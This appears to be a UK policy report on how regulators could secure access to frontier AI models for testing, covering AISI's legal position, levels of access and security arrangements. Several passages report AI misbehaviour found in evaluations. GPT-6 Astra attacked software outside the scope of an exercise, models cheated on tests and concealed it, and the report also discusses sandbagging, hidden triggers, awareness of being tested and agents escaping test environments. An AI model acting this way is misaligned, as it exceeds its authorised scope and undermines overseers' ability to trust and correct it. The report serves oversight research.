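# How UK regulators can secure access to powerful AI models

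## Who tests powerful AI models in Britain, and on what authority?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests the most powerful AI models. It works by agreement with the companies that build them, most of which are American. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to keep one off the market. Britain also has regulators with considerable legal powers, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, but each covers a sector or a type of harm, and none is responsible for examining new models before their release. This was the position at the start of December 2026.

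Whether agreement is enough became a political question that autumn. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI regained access after 17 days, but they think it should stop relying on developers' goodwill. In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's expertise in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but included the lack of any statutory power of access to models among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

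### What a frontier model is, and when someone could test it

AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledges that the term "frontier" is disputed and uses it for the cutting edge of the technology. In practice it means the large general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision). The same model can draft a letter, write software or explain a chemical process. This range of uses makes it awkward to regulate like a car or a medicine, where the maker and the authorities know roughly what the product is for.

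A frontier model goes through four stages, although developers overlap them and sometimes go back a step.

- **Training.** The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised computers, which adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's "weights". Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Unfinished versions exist throughout, and a tester could examine one of them.
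- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff work with the model, for instance to write code or to help build the next model. Nobody outside the company need know that it exists.
- **Limited release.** Selected customers or outside testers get to use it, often under extra conditions.
- **Public release.** Anyone can use the model through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Some developers go further and publish the weights, so that anyone can download a copy and run it.

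AISI most wants pre-deployment access, meaning access before a model reaches customers or the public. The case for early access is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from other people's machines. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that witnesses told the committee that nobody can reliably recall a model once it has spread widely.

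Testing a model shortly before launch is too late for some risks. The committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. It wants safeguards to apply during development as well as at the point of sale.

The case for a government tester starts with the limits of developers' own safety tests. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different thresholds, and each company judges whether its own system meets the threshold it has chosen. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave a similar reason for setting up a public body. It said that most testing took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. DSIT also argued that tests bearing on national security draw on very sensitive knowledge, and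 a state does know things about weapons and its enemies that a company does not. But DSIT went too far in saying that only governments can run such tests, since developers do test for weapons risks.

Early testing also has a more practical benefit, because it gives developers time to repair the flaws that testers find. When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of working with developers to fix weaknesses before models come into wide use (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

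An evaluation may miss one of a model's capabilities or fail to show that a safeguard will hold. DSIT therefore said from the start that AISI would not certify any system as safe.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The leading AI companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. In November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made it a permanent body and named it the AI Safety Institute. They asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, research how to make them safer, and help governments, companies and academics exchange information.

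Under the founding paper, the institute would not act as a regulator or take responsibility for decisions about release. Its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests, nor would they set conditions for putting a model into use. Ministers promised only to "seek" for the institute the access that companies had already pledged to the taskforce.

That document is a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament as a statement of policy and which creates no legal powers. AISI therefore lacks a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament that establishes a body and sets its duties and powers. Without one, a government can rename, move or close AISI without changing the law. Ministers have since renamed it and announced its transfer to another department.

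On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the new priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team to work alongside the Home Office. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work would not change, but that is hard to reconcile with its founding paper, which had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things to evaluate. Its work on weapons and cyber risks, which dominate the argument about access, changed less.

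Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished DSIT, and on 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The page on AISI's website that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, still places the institute within DSIT. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, had only recently taken up those posts. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), de Zoete had helped to set up the institute, and he joined when its interim director was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

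A place in the Cabinet Office puts AISI nearer to the Prime Minister and may give its warnings more weight, but it adds nothing to the institute's legal powers. Reorganisation also risks driving away the scarce specialists AISI depends on. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

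The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded compared with similar bodies. In mid-2026 it put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, many of them from industry and academic laboratories. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. The autumn Budget brought a further £120 million for testing and for developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The industry association techUK, which had lobbied for more AISI funding, called the sum a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The US government's testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's funding pays for staff and computers, but developers still decide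 whether it has a new model to test.

### What ministers could do about a dangerous model

In January 2026 an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the public release of a frontier model if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 14 January. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an online record of parliamentary business, includes the exchange.

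He said that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, and that sector-specific laws give powers to act where there are serious risks. As examples, he said that the Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky suppliers, including AI suppliers, out of public sector work, and that various other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents. He added that AISI's partnership with the developers complements these laws.

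Neither example covers the case the MP described. A ban on public contracts would leave the model on sale to everyone else. Laws on dangerous chemicals and pathogens can restrict materials and punish people who misuse them, but they do not stop the release of a model that explains how to misuse them. Narayan's reply for the government named no power to delay or prohibit a release, although the MP had asked about one directly. A short written answer may not list every relevant power, and a more general one might apply in an emergency. But ten months later, the committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps.

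The government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use is reasonable, because much of the harm that AI can do depends on the setting. A model that is harmless in a translation app could be dangerous if a hospital let it set drug doses, and a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a general AI authority would. The approach works best where an identifiable organisation uses the model and already answers to a regulator. It works badly for weapons, because the users are terrorists or hostile states, which no regulator supervises. To act on the model itself, the state has to intervene earlier, at the developer.

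### The regulators with legal powers

Five public bodies come up most often in this debate, and all of them have powers that AISI lacks.

- **Ofcom**, the communications regulator, oversees broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media, search and certain other online services to deal with illegal content and to protect children.
- **The Information Commissioner** enforces data protection law, which applies to personal data that a developer gathers for training or that a model handles in use.
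- **The Competition and Markets Authority** reviews mergers and acts against anti-competitive conduct and unfair treatment of consumers, in AI as in other markets.
- **The Financial Conduct Authority** supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, including when they use AI to do it.
- **The Bank of England** looks after the stability of the financial system and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises banks and insurers.

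Each of the five regulators can demand information and impose penalties within its own field. A bank that lets a model advise its customers, for example, answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for the advice. But if a developer has trained a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens and has not yet sold it to anyone, that capability falls outside the ordinary work of all five.

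### Testing, demanding information and stopping a release

Much of the argument about "access" runs together three things that a public authority might be able to do.

Access to test is the ability to run a model and see what it does. It can range from typing in questions to studying the model's internal workings. AISI has this access by consent.

A power to demand information lets an authority require documents and answers from a developer, such as its test results or its records of an incident. The authority usually does this through an information notice, a formal demand with penalties for refusal. It can use a notice to obtain what the developer knows and has written down. If the developer never ran a particular test, it has no result to hand over, and an authority without access to the model cannot run the test itself. Britain's sector regulators hold powers of this kind, each for its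 own purposes.

No British body has a power written specifically for frontier models to block or delay their release or attach conditions to it. Such conditions might require the developer to fix a named flaw before launch or to sell only to customers it has vetted.

A body can have one of these without the others. Suppose AISI tests a new model and finds that it gives real help with making a nerve agent. AISI can tell the developer and ministers, but if the developer disagrees with the finding, the launch can go ahead. Now suppose a regulator could forbid the launch but could neither test the model nor demand the company's results. It would have to rely on what the company chose to disclose, and its decision would be difficult to defend in court.

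The committee drew much the same distinctions. It said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. It would have AISI supply technical evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament decide which risks are acceptable, and a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, hold the power to delay or prohibit deployment.

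Burnham had not gone that far in his evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He told MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. In the release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street said that he had asked the AI companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. The release also promised one measure with legal force, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As No 10 described it, the bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. It would not require a developer to let anyone test the model behind an attack.

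## What access does a regulator need to reach a sound judgement?

The access a regulator needs depends on what it wants to find out. Typing questions into a public chatbot is enough to learn whether a customer can get dangerous advice from it. Testers need a version without filters to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. They probably need to study the model's internal workings to learn whether it is concealing an ability. All of this takes time, computing power and information that only the developer has. Testers who lack these can still report the problems they find, but they will struggle to rule out others. These limits apply to AISI and to any future regulator that relies on its results.

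### How researchers came to describe access in levels

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Testers with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and the calculations between input and output. Grey-box access falls between the two.

By 2023 developers had largely stopped publishing their most capable models. This slowed the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also shut out independent researchers. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what access those researchers needed and proposed that developers provide the minimum each piece of research requires, through a controlled interface. Developers could then let a researcher get outputs from a model without also letting them inspect it, train it further or modify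 it.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) went further in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that black-box access was inadequate even though, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on it. They gave several reasons. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a failure triggered only by an odd phrase. Auditors cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

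Casper and colleagues are convincing about what black-box testers cannot rule out, but it is less clear how much better white-box testers would do with a language model. Some of the best evidence came from image-recognition systems, where access to the internals makes it far easier to find inputs that cause failures. They acknowledged that this is harder with text and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

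*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent scheme. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combines them into three levels. The first level provides black-box access, limited information and at least 20 working days. The second also lets testers train the model further and control more of how it generates text, and gives them a detailed account of the developer's own tests. The third gives access to the model's internals and the full internal reports, and allows more than 20 days.

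Other recent work defines the same terms differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access means a partial view of the model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigations after an incident, it means access to usage logs and instructions but not to the internals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them separately. RUSI, the defence think tank that published the *Framework* paper, held an event on the subject in May, and its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that there was still no shared working definition of access. An agreement that promised AISI "grey-box access" would therefore leave it largely unclear what testers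 could do. It would be safer to list the operations they may carry out.

### The public product and black-box access

A regulator needs no special arrangement to test a product that is already on sale, but any serious problem it finds will already have reached the public. It can check whether ordinary users can obtain harmful answers and whether the product behaves as the developer advertised. It cannot learn much about the underlying model. If the product refuses to help with a weapon, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and withhold it. Developers also limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period, which can leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions from.

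Black-box access before release deals with the last of these difficulties and lets testers look for dangerous answers and ways around the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this access as typical for outside evaluations today.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this yields concrete evidence about the particular system. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim now looks too strong, since models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may act differently. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios that none of the models they examined could reliably distinguish from real use, but they still listed models' awareness of testing among their study's limitations.

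### Visible reasoning and tests without safeguards

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers often hide or summarise these steps in the public product, but they can show testers the full text. This helps testers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, and sometimes reveals a plan that is missing from the final answer.

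Testers cannot rely completely on a model's chain of thought. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. The models often did not reason about cheating in their chain of thought, and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI likewise said in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that its results showed the importance of developing ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

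To measure what a model can do, testers also need access to it without its safeguards. OpenAI describes its own layers of safeguards as refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that check for abuse while the system is running, and later detection of misuse. A tester can ask the developer to switch off the classifiers, to supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, or to do both. The results mean different things in each case, so a test report should state which safeguards were active. The label "black-box" does not specify this. Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions and access with classifiers switched off as black-box, because testers still see only inputs and outputs.

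AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release shows how much this matters. AISI gave the model a security exercise inside a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the exercise without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed such an attack.

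A test with the classifiers on could not have shown this, because OpenAI designed them to block this kind of activity. If AISI had left them on and recorded no attacks, it could not have told whether Astra had attempted none or the classifiers had blocked them. It also could not have found that Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference matters wherever the classifiers might fail or be absent, for example if the developer uses the model internally without them.

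The test does not show how often the public version of Astra would complete such an attack. To find that out, AISI would have to run the same exercise with the normal safeguards on. The 29.2% figure also warrants some caution, because Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It may also have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation of the results. AISI concluded only that it is possible the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

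### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Customers do it to adapt a model to their work, and testers can do it to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Testing for this matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, because outsiders will then be able to do the same.

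Some safeguards look sound until someone fine-tunes the model. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of open-weight protein models, which are used in biological research. The models' developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The assessment found this method effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Testers who could only query such a model would have seen that the method worked, but not that fine-tuning might undo it.

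At about this level, developers can also show testers the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, testers with black-box access might have to ask a thousand times or more to see it. Seeing the probabilities lets them estimate the chance of that answer from far fewer attempts. This works well for short answers but is probably less useful when a model spends hours on a task and takes hundreds of steps.

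Fine-tuning cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers who fail to bring it out may have used poor examples or stopped too early.

### White-box access

White-box access lets testers calculate how small changes to an input, or to the model's internal state, would alter its output. They can use these calculations to search systematically for a failure, where a black-box tester would have to guess. They can also examine activations, the values the model computes while producing an answer, to see what information it is using.

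Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can try many conversations and look for differences in the answers, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they do not, the tester has much better evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently.

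At this level, a regulator is asking whether a model has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and whether it is "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test). Both are hard to tell from the model's outputs alone. In late 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

These methods are still immature. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evidence that white-box access uncovers more comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, they had found no published case of an outside evaluator using it on a closed model, though there may have been private trials. A regulator has good reason to seek white-box access for the most dangerous models, but it should not treat a test that finds no problems as proof that a model is safe.

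### Documents, staff and earlier versions

Testers work faster and make fewer mistakes when they know what the developer knows. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: what went into the training data, how the developer will set up the model for customers, which safeguards it uses, and the results of its own tests. With those test results, outside testers can focus on what the developer missed and check whether its public safety claims match its own evidence.

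Developers can claim to have shared information while sharing very little. OpenAI once assured METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR could not check it without seeing the results. A regulator that has to justify its decisions would need the test reports themselves, including how many times the company ran each test and under what conditions.

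Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. A company may report that a model fell below its danger threshold without explaining why it chose that threshold, or whether any staff objected. The developer's engineers can also give practical help. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and the developer has already done that work.

Training checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points during training. Testers can compare them to see when a dangerous ability appeared and whether later safety training removed it or only taught the model to refuse. Checkpoints also let testers start early, as when AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The developer may keep changing the model after such a test, so testers also need either a final check on the release version or a full account of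 what has changed.

### Models that stay inside the company

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models that a company's staff can use and those available to outsiders. The post focuses mainly on the risk that independent safety researchers will have weaker tools. Because of the same gap, a regulator may run all of its tests on an older model than the one the company's staff are using.

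To judge an internal model, the regulator needs to know that it exists, who uses it, what it may do without human approval, and how the company monitors it. An internal model might have access to the company's own code, which customers would not. Testing a later public version would not reveal this. AISI has some experience here, since it described in a July 2026 blog post efforts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

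### The minimum access for each question

The table gives the least access that could support a useful answer to each question. In every case testers would learn more with deeper access.

| Regulator's question | Minimum access | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary users get harmful help from a product on sale? | The public product | What the model can do without its safeguards |
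| Will the safeguards on a new product withstand attack? | Black-box access before release, with the safeguards on | Whether a more skilled attacker would succeed |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Safeguards-off access, visible reasoning and a large computing budget | Whether better tools or more computing would reveal greater ability |
| Does the model take harmful actions that nobody requested? | Safeguards-off access, with time for many repeated runs | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that changes when the model detects a test |
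| Could someone restore an ability that the developer tried to remove? | Fine-tuning | Whether other training examples would work better |
| Is the model hiding an ability or a harmful trigger? | White-box access, ideally with training checkpoints | A good deal, because the methods are immature |
| Did the developer test properly and report the results honestly? | Internal test reports and staff interviews | Dangers for which the developer never tested |
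| Is a model that the company uses only internally under control? | Notice that it exists, records of its use and safeguards-off access | Uses that the company did not record |

### Time, computing and the number of runs

An AI model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers have to repeat their tests. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

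1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. This is because the chance of missing it in every run is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each run, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. If each run takes ten hours and the developer allows 20 at a time, the tester needs 15 rounds, or 150 hours, which is more than six days of continuous testing.

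The same calculation for other rates shows how quickly the burden grows.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at ten hours a run, 20 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2% of runs (Astra's rate in AISI's test) | 9 | 10 hours |
| 6.3% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol's rate) | 47 | 30 hours |
| 1% of runs | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |

A short test would almost certainly have caught Astra's behaviour, but it could easily miss something that happens once in a thousand runs. Over a million tasks, that would happen about a thousand times.

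Rate limits make a large difference to what a tester can detect. Suppose the developer allows only five runs at once and gives the tester a week. Working day and night, the tester can complete 80 runs, which gives a 55% chance of seeing the behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. If the behaviour doesn't appear in those 80 runs, it could still plausibly occur in as many as 3.7% of runs.

Ten hours is realistic for a difficult task. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built as a hard test of hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the typical run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With 20 runs at a time, 299 runs would take roughly ten days for GPT-6.2 Astra and 27 days for GPT-6 Astra.

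They would cost about $50,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $128,000 for the older model, which AISI could easily afford. Getting enough capacity on the developer's computers would be harder. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so 20 runs at once would need about 95 million tokens an hour.

Few tests come near 299 runs. In one 2026 cyber exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. Even if a single model had done all 122, the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would have been about 71%. The exercise was meant to compare the two networks, not to search for rare events.

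The formula is somewhat optimistic in practice because it assumes that the behaviour is equally likely in every run. A model might show the behaviour only in a particular situation that the testers never thought to create, and 299 runs of a different scenario would not reveal it. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across different settings.

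A low cap on computing power can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and it regards even its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Those runs were plenty to show that the model could pass the test, but AISI would have learned much less if all 12 had failed.

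Testers often get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days testers can run tests they have already prepared and find obvious faults, but they usually cannot design new tests, repeat failed ones or investigate a surprising result. More time can also help the developer, because testers are less likely to mistake cheating by the model or a faulty test for a dangerous ability.

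### The developers' case for less access

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could expose their models and trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google funded, describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack the information they need. Even limited access carries some risk. Outsiders who see a model's word probabilities, for instance, may be able to work out details of its design.

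Outside testing also takes up the time of the engineers who know the model best, often just before a launch. A month's delay could be expensive in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks, and the developer might improve the model in the meantime, making some of the results obsolete. Developers can also argue that regulators should judge the product people will use, with its safeguards in place, rather than a version with them removed.

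The comparison with cars works for most consumer harms, but it is weaker for weapons and cyber-attacks, where the regulator is worried about people who will try to disable the safeguards. OpenAI appears to accept the need for cyber testing without safeguards, since it reports, without objecting, that AISI disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability.

When Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it argued more broadly that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right that source code reveals little about how a trained model will behave, because most of what the model has learned is in its weights. However, this is not a reason to stop testers from studying the weights.

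Narrower access can still produce valuable results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but did its later testing on the released product. It could take control of the agent's computer session about half the time by combining the flaws with another technique. Studying the weights in detail might have added little to that investigation.

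Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would justify fine-tuning and more information. They would reserve white-box access for exceptional cases, such as when a release decision depends on the results. They believe developers could provide the middle level of access today without serious security risks. This seems a sensible compromise, and it would spare developers a full investigation of every small change.

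Someone has to decide which model updates are minor. At present the developer decides, because it has the test results and the regulator does not. A regulator would need at least a summary of those results to decide how much further access to ask for.

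## How can access be given without exposing the model?

A developer can let outsiders test a model in depth without giving them a copy. The simplest way is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let testers reach it over a secure connection. This protects the model better than the tests, because the developer can usually see what the testers ask. Newer hardware can hide each side's secrets from the other, but it has had only small trials. Testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took action against real people on the live internet, so rules for access have to cover the tester as well as the developer.

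### What each side wants to protect

Developers worry most about their weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and, with some training, remove its refusals. A developer could also lose trade secrets, such as how it trained the model and on what data. Developers also worry about the version without safeguards, because a thief or a dishonest tester could use it for the kind of attack the tests are meant to prevent.

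Models have leaked from outside researchers before. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave approved researchers its language model LLaMA in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Letting the researchers use the model remotely, instead of giving them a copy, would have prevented that leak.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, might have sent OpenAI's models automated queries on a large scale and trained a new model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Government testers also send huge numbers of queries, so a developer may find it hard to tell testing from distillation by the traffic alone.

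The regulator also needs to keep its test questions secret. Questions about weapons may draw on classified knowledge, and a developer that reads them learns what the government knows and fears. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building checks into AI hardware, warns that a developer could also use the questions to train the model to hide its true ability on those tasks. Test questions can also get into training data by accident, and the model then scores better than it would on unfamiliar ones.

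The regulator may test a different model from the one customers get, either because the developer intends this or because the developer has kept changing the model.

A proper test needs information that each side has good reason to keep from the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem".

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

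Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework after RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of frontier developers. Members of the group and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

The framework has seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Under the framework, these risks could lead to the model being used as a weapon. A matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps noticeably, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows four of the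 seven risks.

| What the tester can do or see | Theft of the model | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| See or change system settings | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Medium |
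| See training data | Not rated | Low | High | Not rated |
| See the developer's test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Use connected tools and software | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Reach the computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model carries the most risk overall, and that asking questions and seeing test results carry the least. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make every kind of access more dangerous, but they have cheap, familiar remedies, such as physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

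Developers should not treat a "high" rating as a reason to refuse access, because the rating does not measure how likely the harm is. Read access to the weights is the main route to stealing them, but a tester with strong security may never lose them. The paper describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of its examples come from ordinary crime and commercial disputes, and only the LLaMA leak clearly involves researchers whom a developer had approved.

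The framework also excludes access by government regulators. A state can vet its staff and prosecute people who leak secrets, which probably lowers some of the risks for AISI. Other risks may be higher, because hostile states already try to break into government systems.

The paper recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers first agree on what each level of access means. They should then agree on how to grant, secure, monitor and withdraw access, with evaluators asking only for what a test needs and developers making it technically difficult to extract more. Finally, they should share information about security incidents and revise the ratings as evidence comes in. The proposals are sensible, but they leave the hardest decision, how much access is enough, to later negotiation.

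### Remote access and testing on the developer's premises

Developers and testers can divide control in four main ways. The details would differ between agreements, but the logs would probably look something like this.

| Arrangement | Who controls the computers | Likely logs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored remote interface | The developer runs the model, and the tester runs the test software | The developer has accounts, times, questions and answers. The tester has full transcripts |
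| Developer's premises | The developer | The developer has a record of all activity on its machines. The tester has the notes and results it may take away |
| Secure enclave | A cloud company or other host, running software that both sides have approved | The host knows that a test ran and for how long. Both sides have proof of which software ran |
| Government facility | The government | The government has a record of every use. The developer has what the government chooses to report |

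With a monitored remote interface, the developer loads the test version onto its own servers and opens accounts for named testers. They log in from their own offices, send questions and receive answers. If they are testing an agent, its commands can run on the testers' machines while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer watches for suspicious patterns and closes the accounts when the test ends.

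A regulator can test a model remotely through an account on the developer's systems. This suits long tests with many runs, and the weights never leave the company. Security can fail if someone steals a login or the developer forgets to close an account. The regulator has less protection than the developer, because it cannot check that the developer has kept any promise not to read its questions, or that the right model is answering them. The developer can also cut the connection at any moment.

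Testing on the developer's premises allows deeper access with less risk of theft. Testers work in a secure room on company machines, which the company can disconnect from the internet. They can study the model's internals, read confidential documents and ask the engineers questions. Before they leave, the company checks what they are taking.

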